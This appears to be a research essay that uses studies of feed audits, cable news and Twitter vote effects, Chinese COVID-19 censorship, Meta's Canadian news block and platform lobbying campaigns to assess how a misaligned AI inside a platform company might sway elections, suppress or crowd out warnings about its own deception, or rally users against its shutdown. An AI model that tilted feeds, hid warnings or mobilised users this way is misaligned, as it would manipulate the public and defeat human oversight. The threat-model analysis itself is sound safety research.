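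Prama and colleagues tried to separate the effect of party from that of popularity. Posts from the AfD, BSW and the CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party, still appeared more often than their engagement predicted. But party explained only about 1% of the variation in how often posts appeared, and everything the researchers could measure explained about 7%. With so much unexplained, outsiders could miss a deliberate push or mistake an innocent cause for one. Musk's support for the AfD also cannot explain why X showed BSW's posts so often. BSW then fell just short of the 5% of votes it needed to stay in parliament.

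### TikTok, and claims of the opposite tilt

TikTok's recommendations seem to have leaned the same way in Germany. According to The Insider's *The hate algorithm*, the campaign group Global Witness found that 78% of political recommendations on TikTok before the 2025 election were about the AfD, compared with 63% on X. The two platforms have different owners, so a shared cause, such as AfD supporters posting more engaging material, seems more likely than both owners having the same plan.

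These percentages also cover only political posts. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), a sock puppet account followed German parties and political media during the same election, and only about 9.7% of its TikTok feed was political. If both figures applied to the same account, about one video in 13 would concern the AfD. The share would probably be much smaller for someone who followed no politics.

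The largest TikTok audit covered the 2024 US election. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 new accounts a week in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts played up to 400 videos favouring one party on the first day, then spent six days playing whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers used three language models to label the politics of the recommended videos that had transcripts.

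Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the opposing side than the Republican ones. Both differences favour Republicans and remained after the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers. But TikTok also knows how long people watch each video, which those public counts leave out. The tilt came mainly from videos that attacked the other party, which might hold people's attention longer. The results cover only 323 of 567 attempted runs, partly because TikTok's bot detection shut down some accounts.

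The Media Research Center, a conservative American group, has repeatedly reported the opposite tilt on X. NewsBusters' *Exposed X Algorithm Propping Up Harris Amid Trump VP Announcement* (2024) claimed that X gave Kamala Harris more reach than Trump's possible running mates. The claim was based on X's published code and answers from Grok, which are weaker evidence than a record of real feeds. Schneider's *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* (2025) claimed that X was still boosting Democrats in Congress and holding back Republicans.

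Most of the audits of X and TikTok found a tilt to the right, though of very different sizes and for different kinds of user. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, cites another audit that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors. None of these audits measured votes, and a feed that shows Republicans more Republican videos may reach few people whose votes could change.

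### How Fox News changed votes

Economists have measured the effect of slanted media on votes, most thoroughly with Fox News, a conservative American television channel that launched in October 1996. Local cable companies added it at different times, often depending on when they reached a deal or had a free slot. By the 2000 election, some towns could therefore watch it while neighbouring towns with similar politics could not.

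DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared how the Republican vote share changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns with and without Fox News. The share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had the channel. The researchers also checked whether those towns had already been moving to the right faster than the others, and found no sign of this in elections before Fox News existed.

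"The Fox News Effect" estimated that the channel added about 200,000 Republican votes nationwide in the 2000 presidential election, probably enough to decide such a close race. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that rival media weaken a slanted source's influence. The effect had not faded by 2004, but Fox News was still broadcasting, so we can't infer how long it would last after exposure ended.

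A decade later, *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the towns listed in the data as lacking Fox News in 2000 actually had it. With better data, the original method gave an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

They also developed a new test based on channel numbers. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and Fox News's number in each town depended largely on when the cable company had space. A typical difference in position added about 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among people who watched more because of the channel's position. The researchers also looked at satellite viewers, who have the same channel numbers everywhere. Fox News was no more popular with them in places where its local cable number was low, so cable companies did not seem to be giving it better positions where people already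 liked it.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewing and voting. In their model, removing Fox News from cable would have cut the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as the audience grew and the channel moved to the right. The later estimates are less certain than the first because nearly every cable system carried Fox News by then, so the researchers could no longer check them against towns without it.

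The same model gives a worst case for control by a single owner. If one owner had run CNN, Fox News and MSNBC in 2008, switching all three from the most effective Democratic slant to the most effective Republican one would have moved the vote by almost 29 points, compared with under 5 points in 2000. Most of the increase comes from the model's assumption that influence accumulates over years. The experiments on feeds have not found such accumulation so far.

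In the model, slanted channels lose viewers who disagree, and Fox News could have gained about 35 minutes of viewing per person a week in 2008, on top of roughly 60, by moving towards the centre. A television channel has to show everyone the same slant, but a feed can show slanted posts only to people who are likely to tolerate them. A platform could therefore lose less of its audience than a channel would, although it would still need to know who those people are.

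### How Twitter changed votes

The natural experiment on Twitter began at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas where the company advertised in March 2007. VoxEU's *How Twitter affected 2016 presidential election* reports that the advertising quadrupled Twitter's growth rate. Festival-goers kept using Twitter at home, their friends joined, and their counties still had more users years later.

In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024) compared counties where followers of the festival's account had joined Twitter that month with counties where followers had joined earlier. Both kinds of county contained people interested in the festival, but the first got a larger push towards Twitter. Their election results had not differed in the relevant way before Twitter launched, as far back as 1924.

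A 10% increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Trump's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. The change came from independents and moderates. The researchers found no clear effect on races for Congress or on earlier presidential elections, so Twitter did not make people more Democratic in general. Tweets about Trump leaned Democratic, and his own tweets may have put off moderates.

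In 2020, Twitter's ranking boosted Republican legislators more than Democratic ones, while the service as a whole reduced votes for the Republican presidential candidate. Predicting the effect on votes from the audit would therefore have given the wrong direction. The two findings are compatible because the natural experiment measures the effect of having more Twitter users, not the effect of ranking. Trump might have lost more or fewer votes with a chronological feed.

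### The persuasion rate

Fox News and Twitter reached different numbers of people, so their effects on the vote are hard to compare directly. DellaVigna and Kaplan use a persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it changes:

persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already convinced

In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, turnout was 46.3% among people assigned to a visit from a canvasser and 42.2% in a comparison group. Canvassers reached 27% of the first group, so dividing the 4.1-point difference by 0.27 gives an effect on turnout of 15.2 points among the people reached. Since 57.8% of the comparison group did not vote, dividing again by 0.578 gives a persuasion rate of about 26%.

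| Message | What people did | Persuasion rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvasser's visit, 1998 | Voted | 26% | DellaVigna and Kaplan |
| Phone call to people aged 18 to 30, 2000 | Voted | 4.5% | DellaVigna and Kaplan |
| Free *Washington Post* subscription, 2005 | Said they voted Democratic | 11% | DellaVigna and Kaplan |
| Fox News, counting anyone who recalled watching in the past week | Voted Republican | 3% to 8% | DellaVigna and Kaplan |
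| Fox News, counting only people who watched for a full half hour | Voted Republican | 12% to 28% | DellaVigna and Kaplan |
| Twitter, 2016 and 2020 | Voted against Trump | 8.6% and 9.4% | Fujiwara and colleagues |

The two rows on Fox News describe the same votes. The rate more than triples because the stricter definition of a viewer attributes the change to fewer people. These figures predate the correction to the Fox News data. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated a rate of 58% for Fox News in 2000, which shows how sensitive the measure is to the method. A persuasion rate doesn't account for the amount of exposure, so one phone call and four years of television count the same.

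### What a tilted feed could do to a close election

Suppose a feed reaches 40% of voters in a two-candidate race and gets 1 in 100 of the voters it reaches to switch to the favoured candidate. That candidate's vote share rises by 0.4 percentage points (40% × 1%) and the other's falls by the same amount, so the margin between them changes by 0.8 points. With 10 million voters, 40,000 people switch and the margin changes by 80,000 votes.

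If half of the people reached already supported the favoured candidate, changing the votes of 1 in 100 of them would require a persuasion rate of 2%, which is lower than any rate in the table. But the rates in the table include people who might otherwise have stayed at home, and winning over a non-voter moves the margin by one vote, while switching an opponent's voter moves it by two. The Twitter rate also measures the effect of years of use, while an AI that tilted a feed would change only part of what people saw.

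A shift of 0.8 points would matter only in very close races. In the 2020 US presidential election, Joe Biden won Georgia by about 0.2 points, Arizona by 0.3 and Wisconsin by 0.6. Losing all three would have left him tied with Trump in the electoral college. The same shift would not have changed the winner of the 2024 US election or of Poland's presidential election in 2025, which was decided by about 1.8 points.

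Several things would probably reduce the shift. If the tilt stopped a month before the vote and its effect faded as quickly as that of a conversation with an AI, about 40% would remain, or 0.32 points. If rival media then cancelled half of that, 0.16 points would remain. If the losing side noticed and won back a quarter of that, the final shift would be 0.12 points, about half of Biden's margin in Georgia. The last two reductions are assumed for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a feed.

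Since the X algorithm experiment did not change party allegiance, 1 in 100 may also be too high for votes between two well-known candidates.

On the other hand, an AI would have no reason to stop a month early, and the losing side could not respond to a tilt it had not noticed. If rival media were the only thing reducing the effect, the margin would move by 0.4 percentage points. That would have flipped Georgia and Arizona in 2020 but not Wisconsin, and Biden would still have won. An AI would also have to start before it knew which states would be that close.

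## Platforms that withhold news and warnings

An AI trying only to delay public alarm would not need to change how anyone votes. Chinese platforms blocked messages about COVID-19 at the start of the pandemic, and Meta has kept news off its feeds in Canada since 2023. People made those decisions, but the results give some idea of what an AI could do with the same controls.

### The first weeks of COVID-19 in China

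On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, and seven other people warned WeChat groups about an outbreak of an unknown disease. The next day, Wuhan's health commission issued its first public notice, and the live-streaming app YY began blocking 45 keywords related to the outbreak. They included "unknown Wuhan pneumonia", "Wuhan seafood market" and "SARS variation", a reference to the deadly 2003 epidemic. Four days after Li sent his message, police summoned him and told him to sign a letter accusing him of false comments that had "severely disturbed the social order". The authorities did not tell the public the full extent of the outbreak, including that the virus could spread between people, until about 20 January.

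The record of what YY blocked is complete because the app stores its keyword list on users' phones and checks each chat message against it before sending. Ruan, Knockel and Crete-Nishihata (2020) explain in *Censored Contagion* that their group, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, had tracked the list every hour since 2015.

WeChat checks messages on Tencent's servers, so the researchers had to find its rules by testing. They sent the text of news articles to a group chat of three test accounts and noted which messages failed to reach the account with a Chinese phone number. They then shortened each blocked text to find the words responsible. WeChat often blocks combinations of words, so a message might get through if it mentioned Xi Jinping or the spread of the epidemic, but not if it mentioned both.

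Between 1 January and 15 February 2020, they found 516 blocked combinations about the virus.

| Subject | Combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| China's top leaders | 192 | Xi Jinping + epidemic spread |
| Government bodies and policies | 138 | Wuhan + conceal epidemic |
| Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau | 99 | Masks + Taiwan + export + country |
| Speculation about the outbreak | 38 | Wuhan + infection + tens of thousands |
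| Factual information | 23 | Wuhan + happens + people-to-people transmission + virus |
| Li Wenliang | 19 | Coronavirus + people-to-people transmission + Li Wenliang |
| Petitions and collective action | 7 | Wuhan + five demands |

Most of the factual combinations came from articles that people in mainland China could already read. WeChat also blocked messages that mentioned both the coronavirus and the US Centers for Disease Control, which could have stopped people from passing on medical advice. Ruan and colleagues do not know what orders the companies received. The government holds platforms liable for what users post, so the companies may have blocked more than it asked them to.

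The researchers found 132 blocked combinations in January and 384 in the first half of February. WeChat probably tightened its rules, but the researchers could only discover blocks on words that appeared in their sample of news, and they may have had more articles about the virus to test in February. The January figure also covers the whole month, so it doesn't show how much WeChat blocked before 20 January, when a delay would have mattered most.

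### How much delay the blocking caused

The keyword lists show what the platforms blocked, but not how much the blocking delayed people from learning of the virus. About three weeks passed between YY's first blocks and the official disclosure. We can't attribute all of that time to the blocking, because officials were also withholding information and police were punishing people who shared it. Fear of the police might have kept people quiet even without the blocks, and if the police had not punished anyone, warnings might have spread in words that YY had not listed.

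Even a small share of the delay could have been important. If infections double every six days, for example, a 20-day delay means about ten times as many infections by the time people respond. If blocking accounted for only three of those days, it would still mean 41% more infections.

The blocking did not prevent public anger. Li caught the virus and died around 6 February, aged 33. People mourned him and criticised the authorities online and offline. On Weibo, China's largest microblogging service, some used a hashtag demanding freedom of speech. By then, more than five weeks had passed since his warning, and Wuhan had been under lockdown for two weeks. Such anger is a serious problem for a government that wants to stay in power, but it might not matter to a misaligned AI that needed only a few weeks of quiet.

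### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, distinguishes three methods in her book *Censored* (2018). Fear uses the threat of punishment to deter people from sharing or seeking information. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or harder to reach. Flooding surrounds it with other material so that people are less likely to notice it.

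The response to COVID-19 used both fear and friction. Ruan and colleagues cite a count of 254 cases in which the authorities penalised people for "spreading rumours" between 22 and 28 January, after the official disclosure. A platform company can suspend accounts, but it has no police, so an AI inside one would have to rely mainly on friction (making information harder to find) and flooding (crowding it out with other content). A ranking system can do both at once by moving a warning down the feed and putting something else in its place.

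Friction works especially well on people who aren't looking for the information. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already paid for tools to get around China's internet censorship, then gave a random selection of the rest free, fast access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half of those who received access and nothing else never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

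Another group also received encouragement for the first four months, starting with newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from that of Chinese media. Four quizzes followed, each paying students $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. These students kept reading foreign news after the encouragement ended, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the free subscription ran out.

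These students also knew more about censored events, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. On a ranking that combined all the outcomes, the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The students became more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to protest.

Chen and Yang think students given only access ignored foreign news because students underestimated its value until they had read some. In the American Economic Association's summary of the work, Yang concludes that "we need to tell people where to look." Fear does not seem to explain why these students ignored the news. When asked directly, 68.9% of students said they did not trust the central government. A method that hid individual answers gave an estimate of 69.7%, so few students seemed to be concealing their distrust.

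Information also spread only weakly between students. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulation, this was not enough for the news to reach most students, even if many more had free access. The simulated student population did become fully informed if every student also received the encouragement.

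These results suggest that an uncensored rival to a platform might do little to spread a warning unless someone directs people to it. But the students were mostly missing political news, such as stories about inequality and labour unrest. People who thought they were in immediate danger would presumably search harder.

### When a sudden block backfires

Censorship can also send people towards the material it is meant to hide. Chen and Yang describe a study by Hobbs and Roberts of China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Demand for tools to get around censorship rose, and many of the new users then visited other blocked sites for the first time. Similarly, some students in the Beijing experiment spent significantly more time reading *The Economist* when they realised that China had blocked it in April 2016.

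In both cases, people knew about the block. Instagram's users had also lost a service they used for everyday purposes, so even those with no interest in politics had a reason to get around the block. An AI that ranked warnings lower in a feed would avoid this problem as long as the rest of the feed remained interesting.

### Canada's feeds without news

Meta removed news in Canada suddenly and publicly, but left the rest of the service working. In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which requires the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news organisations. Meta responded by blocking news from Canadian and foreign outlets for Facebook and Instagram users in Canada. The block was fully in place by 9 August.

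In *Old News, New Reality* (2024), the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, compared a few weeks in mid-2023 with the same weeks a year later. Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram, and 43% across all the social media platforms the group tracked. The group estimated that people saw news posts about 11 million fewer times a day. That estimate is rough because it relies on the ratio of views to engagement from Meta's 2020 experiments on American users.

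National outlets recovered better than local ones. *Like it or Not* (Davla, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found that the broadcasters CBC, CTV and Global News kept their total engagement by moving to TikTok, which supplied 73.5% of it by July 2024. Smaller local outlets had less than half the engagement they had before the block. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that in the first six months, engagement fell by 89% for outlets in rural areas and by 48% for those in large cities. Several owners of local newspapers were also in financial trouble at the time, so the block may not explain the whole difference.

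Users found ways around the block. Some altered web addresses slightly and told others how to correct them. In political discussion groups on Facebook, screenshots of news articles tripled within four months and drew as much engagement as news links had before. People could spread a warning the same way, though a model that can read images could easily find the screenshots.

### How many people noticed

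A year after the block began, only 22% of Canadians knew about it, and 70% of Facebook users said they still used the service for news. When Lavigne and colleagues asked again in January 2026, 41% of Facebook users and 26% of Instagram users knew that news outlets could not publish there. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, pointed out that the survey used an online panel, which is not a random sample of the population.

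Among users who knew about the block, 45% said they had started visiting news websites directly, and 36% said they used a news app. Since 41% of Facebook users knew about it, this suggests that fewer than one in five Facebook users began visiting news sites because of the block. People who follow the news closely are probably more likely both to notice a block and to look elsewhere, so telling everyone else about it might not lead as many of them to do the same.

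Meta had announced this block, and journalists and politicians had argued about it for years. If most Instagram users still didn't know about it, they would be even less likely to notice if a single subject disappeared. But people who study the news noticed the block at once, so an AI trying to delay alarm would have to worry more about those few people than about the average user.

### What happened to people's knowledge

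The Canadian studies measured reach, engagement and awareness, but did not test what people knew before and after the block. Global News' *Many Canadians who voted in 2025 didn't feel fully informed* reports an Ipsos poll in which 57% said they had lacked local news to assess candidates in that year's election or could have used more, but people might have said the same before the block. The nearest experimental evidence is still Meta's 2020 test, in which people who left Facebook did slightly worse on a news quiz.

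Reuters' *When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024) gives some evidence on what replaced the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that sources it considers unreliable received 6.9% of engagement in the 90 days after the block, up from 2.2% before. People didn't necessarily read more of these sources, because their share would rise by that much if engagement with them stayed the same and engagement with all the others fell by 70%. Meta replied that Canadians could still find "authoritative information from a range of sources" on Facebook.

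The block was still in place in early December 2026, more than three years after it began. Meta's Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, hoped to restore news by the end of the year through trade talks between Canada and the US, according to a Politico interview quoted in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026). *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026), a blog post critical of Meta, describes a rumoured deal in which Meta would bring back news and pay nothing for it under the act. The post stresses that this account comes from one anonymous official. The culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss any talks (The Canadian Press, *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal*, 2026). On 2 December the union Unifor wrote to Miller to oppose an exemption (Unifor, *Standing up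 for the Online News Act*, 2026).

### Whether a platform could delay alarm about AI

In an October 2026 survey by AP-NORC, an American polling organisation, most US adults said that AI is developing too fast. An AI inside a platform company would be too late to prevent that concern, but people can have it without knowing that a particular system has begun to deceive its developers. The AI would need to keep them from learning about that specific danger, or from seeing that others took it seriously.

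Whether an AI inside a platform company could keep the public from learning of a danger depends partly on whether people can sense the danger for themselves. Doctors in Wuhan saw patients with a strange pneumonia, and censoring keywords could not stop more people from falling ill. The early signs of a misaligned AI might be a few odd test results or server logs that only a company's staff can see, so most people would know of them only if someone told them. But the staff could contact a journalist or a government official without using the platform.

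Other channels would probably carry such a warning, because it would be national news, and national outlets in Canada were the ones that kept their audience. Lavigne and colleagues also compared news organisations with political influencers during 135 major events between 2023 and 2025. News organisations received 88% of the engagement on TikTok and 68% on YouTube, while influencers received 89% on X. Hiding a warning on one platform would therefore work only if its users did not see it elsewhere. The Beijing students show that people do not always use another source when they have access to one, but nobody on television was telling those students about the story.

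State support makes suppression much easier. China could pressure every large domestic platform and punish people who spoke. Canada's government opposed Meta's news block, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called on the company to lift it during the 2023 wildfires, but Meta kept it in place. A platform can keep news off its own service for years against a government's wishes, at least when no law requires it to carry news, but it cannot silence everyone else. Once governments found out about a hidden warning about AI, they would also probably respond far more strongly than they would to a dispute over payments.

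The longer a platform has to keep a warning from the public, the harder it is to do. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning has a 5% chance each day of reaching the public by another route. The chance of keeping it quiet is about 34% for three weeks, but only 1% for three months. The real chance would depend on how many people knew and what they risked by speaking. Delaying a warning is therefore most useful to an AI already close to its goal. An AI that needed years to gain power would have to keep many separate warnings quiet.

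People already worry about AI, so distracting them would probably be easier than keeping them unaware. A feed could keep showing plenty of stories about AI, such as chatbot mistakes, job losses and quarrels between executives, while giving little space to the one warning that mattered. Users would see no obvious gap, so this might not provoke the reaction that followed the Instagram block.

None of the studies here tested this kind of flooding, and it could fail. A steady supply of stories about AI might make people more worried. If people speak up only after seeing others do so, as in the threshold models, even minor stories could show them that others are worried too. People who are already concerned about AI are also more likely than the Beijing students to look for news about it.

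## Campaigns that use platforms to make people act

A feed can hide a warning without its readers doing anything, but human proxies have to act. In experiments so far, researchers have asked people for little more than a vote, a signature or a few pence for charity. Outside experiments, platform companies have openly asked their users to lobby governments for them. Covert operators with no control over any ranking system have got far fewer people to do much more serious things, including arson.

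### TikTok's call to Congress

On 5 March 2024, members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, sell the app within 165 days. Within two days, TikTok showed users a notice warning of a "total ban". The notice asked for their ZIP code, then prompted them to phone their representative and "tell them to vote NO", according to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024).

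Nobody outside TikTok knows how many people saw the notice. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok on the Clock* (2024) reports that the app had 177 million American users. Some congressional offices received as many as 50 calls, according to Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires*. If all 435 House offices had received 50, the total would be 21,750, or about one call for every 8,100 users. More people probably tried to call, since a Democratic aide told Axios about turning the phones off.

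TikTok's campaign didn't stop the bill. The committee in charge of it approved it 50–0 that same afternoon, the House passed it 352–65 six days later, and President Biden signed it into law on 24 April as part of a larger package. A Republican aide told Axios that the campaign was "backfiring" because the calls had made members livid. But the votes are weak evidence of a backlash, because the bill already had support from both parties and the White House had indicated that Biden would sign it. It might have passed as easily without the notice.

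But the notice gave the bill's supporters a fresh example of what they feared, a foreign-owned app directing Americans to pressure Congress. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call for Inquiry Into Whether TikTok Broke Child Privacy Laws* (2024), two lawmakers complained that some callers appeared to be under 13 and that one child had threatened suicide. They also cited users who said they could get back to their videos only by calling or by restarting the app. If a misaligned AI used a platform to rally people against its own shutdown, the appeal would likewise be a reason to shut it down.

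### Facebook's form letters in India

Facebook's Free Basics let people in India use a small selection of websites without data charges. In late 2015, the country's telecoms regulator was deciding whether to allow such offers, which critics said broke net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Global Voices' *Millions of Indians Slam Facebook's ‘Free Basics’ App* (2015) reported that users who logged in to Facebook found notifications urging them to write to the regulator in support of Free Basics. The notifications went to users across India and some in the US, but the number who saw them is unknown.

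Facebook told the regulator that 11 million people had responded, but the regulator had received 1.89 million responses, according to The News Minute. Even the lower figure is very large for a consultation on telecoms pricing. But the regulator complained in The Christian Science Monitor's *As India considers net neutrality, Facebook mounts a lobbying campaign* that many of the messages were identical templates. Most did not answer the questions it had asked, and when it tried to write back to the senders, the emails bounced.

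The regulator accused Facebook of turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll" (AFP, *Indian regulator slams Facebook in row over free Internet*, 2016). Facebook replied that it had tried to cooperate and that a draft email had used the exact wording of the regulator's four questions. On 8 February 2016 the regulator ruled against offers of this kind, which effectively ended Free Basics in India (World Economic Forum, 2016).

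Facebook got nearly two million people to act but still lost. An official can learn little about how much someone cares from a response that takes a few clicks. An AI could have hidden the template by making each message different, but the regulator would still have been looking for answers to its questions.

### Telegram's messages to whole countries

On 9 May 2023, Telegram sent its users in Brazil a message opposing a bill that would make platforms liable for some of the content they carry. According to The Brazilian Report, Telegram sent the message to every user in the country and claimed in it that "democracy is under attack in Brazil". Brazil Reports' *To avoid being blocked in Brazil, Telegram deletes message* (2023) put the number of recipients in the thousands and reported that Telegram had also asked them to press their deputies to vote against the bill. Neither outlet reported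 how many users did so.

The next day a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, threatened to suspend Telegram and fine it more than $2 million a day, and the company deleted the message, Malay Mail (2023) reported. The court also made Telegram publish a correction, reproduced in Curto News' *Moraes orders Telegram to delete the message about the Fake News PL*, that described the original as "flagrant and illicit disinformation" meant to make users coerce members of parliament.

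The bill later stalled, as Telegram wanted, but Telegram's message may have contributed nothing to this. The Chamber of Deputies had already postponed its vote the week before Telegram sent the message, and Google had spent about $135,000 on advertisements against the same bill.

Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, has since made two more appeals of this kind. On 18 May 2025, while Romanians were voting in a presidential run-off, he said that a Western government, which he hinted was France with a baguette emoji, had asked him to silence conservative voices and that he had refused. He promised not to "restrict the freedoms of Romanian users", and France called the allegations "completely unfounded" (Meduza, 2025). Nicușor Dan, who won the election, called Durov's message "a clear attempt to influence the outcome" (The Star, *Telegram's Durov says French spy chief asked him to ban conservative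 Romanian*, 2025). If Durov meant to help Dan's nationalist opponent, he failed, but nobody has published how many people saw the message or whether it changed any votes.

In February 2026, Durov wrote to all of Telegram's users in Spain to criticise Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's plan to regulate social media (Iniguez De Onzono (2026), in *Spain's Prime Minister hits back at Telegram founder Pavel Durov*). The plan would ban under-16s from social media and allow the prosecution of executives over hate speech. Durov claimed it would force platforms to gather data on every user (Laing (2026), in *Telegram’s Durov says proposed Spanish social media restrictions seek to censor critics*). Again, there is no count of what users did in response. Government sources said the episode showed "the urgent need to regulate social media and mobile messaging apps", Spain in English (2026) reported.

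The Telegram cases are therefore better evidence of how governments respond to a broadcast message than of how it affects readers. In all three countries, officials objected publicly within about a day. Durov could send his messages because nobody at Telegram could overrule him. An AI that sent such a message without permission would have to expect a response from its own company as well as from governments, since the company's staff would receive the message too.

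### When a call to users works

Platforms have sometimes asked users to act and then got the result they wanted. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went dark or altered their pages to protest two US anti-piracy bills. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wikipedia* (2012), 162 million people saw Wikipedia's notice, and 8 million US readers followed its suggestion to look up their representatives. The protesters' preliminary count was 3 million emails and 100,000 phone calls, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *SOPA blackout was biggest online protest in history, backers say* (2012). More senators came out against the Senate bill, and congressional leaders shelved both bills within two days.

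Even if Wikipedia's readers had made all 100,000 calls, only one in 80 of those who looked up a representative would have phoned. The calls were still enough, probably because the protest did not depend on one company. More than 115,000 websites took part, by the organisers' count, and lawmakers could not dismiss it as one firm's self-interest. A misaligned AI confined to one platform could not produce such agreement on its own, though it might join a campaign that people had already started.

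Ride-hailing companies offer a more systematic test, because they asked their users to act in some US states and not in others. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) tracks state laws from 2012 to 2019. Uber and its smaller rival Lyft sent in-app messages directing users to petitions to legalise the service. In states and years with such a campaign, the chance of legalisation was more than four times as high, after the researchers accounted for differences such as taxi protests, lobbying and party control.

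But these campaigns were also associated with stricter rules. The researchers counted how many of four requirements each state imposed: higher insurance, fingerprinting, commercial licences and vehicle inspections. The companies opposed all four, yet the count was over 75% higher in states where they had mobilised users. Ordinary lobbying was associated with legalisation and looser rules. The companies probably chose to campaign where they already faced trouble, so Wen and colleagues used protests by Airbnb hosts to help correct for this. They still make no causal claim, because the politics of ride-hailing and home-sharing may be linked.

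They also found that the stricter rules appeared only where users could edit the message to lawmakers. Passengers wanted the service to be legal, but many also wanted safer cars and vetted drivers, and some may have asked lawmakers for both. People who act for an operator still have their own aims. Uber's use of user campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the company kept hiring more lobbyists. An AI inside a platform company might likewise get more from the firm's existing lobbyists than from its users.

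In 2020, gig companies also used their apps to campaign for California's Proposition 22, which let them treat drivers as contractors. The measure passed, but the companies spent around $200 million on the contest, so the result does not show the effect of the in-app messages alone. *The Unstoppable App Campaign*, a law review article, argues that US free-speech law probably protects such campaigns.

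### Strangers who organised American rallies

Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American accounts on social media, did not control any feed. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen the agency's posts between 2015 and 2017. In a 2023 study, Eady and colleagues looked for an effect of the agency's Twitter accounts by linking survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the accounts they followed during the 2016 election campaign.

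About 1% of these users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, the group least likely to need persuading. Users saw far more posts from ordinary news outlets and politicians. Eady and colleagues found no measurable link between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study covers only Twitter, and it compares people who followed different accounts rather than randomly assigning who saw the posts. It would also miss an effect on a few people.

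The agency did influence a few people's actions. Its staff posed as American activists and organised dozens of rallies in the US, according to special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report. Some drew hundreds of people, while others seem to have drawn few or none. Locals who did not know they were dealing with Russians promoted the events and helped run them. For a rally in Florida, the agency paid one American to build a cage on a truck and another to stand in it dressed as Hillary Clinton in prison uniform, according to the 2018 indictment of its staff.

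These findings are compatible because they concern different people. The rallies needed a few volunteers who already agreed with the cause, and the agency could find them without changing anyone's opinion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, too, signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition. But it is hard to say what the rallies achieved for Russia, because Americans were already holding plenty of rallies for the same candidates.

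### A research centre whose staff did not know their employer

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), OpenAI described a covert campaign with more committed proxies. Russian operatives ran a think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), they paid salaries to researchers in Latin America and directed their work. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre.

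The centre presented itself as a platform for studying relations between India and Latin America. OpenAI said the staff apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" and did the research in good faith (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what they published was original. The operatives mainly used ChatGPT for translation, editing and reports to their superiors, so people did most of the work.

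Teachers, journalists and a politician each did part of the same group's work for their own reasons. The operatives said they posed as an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news site then reported on it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

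OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on a six-point impact scale, on which few campaigns score above 1 or 2 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The scale measures how far a campaign reaches into public discussion, so a high rating does not show that Latin Americans thought worse of Ukraine. The operatives also took credit in their reports for events they had not caused, so evidence from their files needs outside confirmation. The school event had that confirmation.

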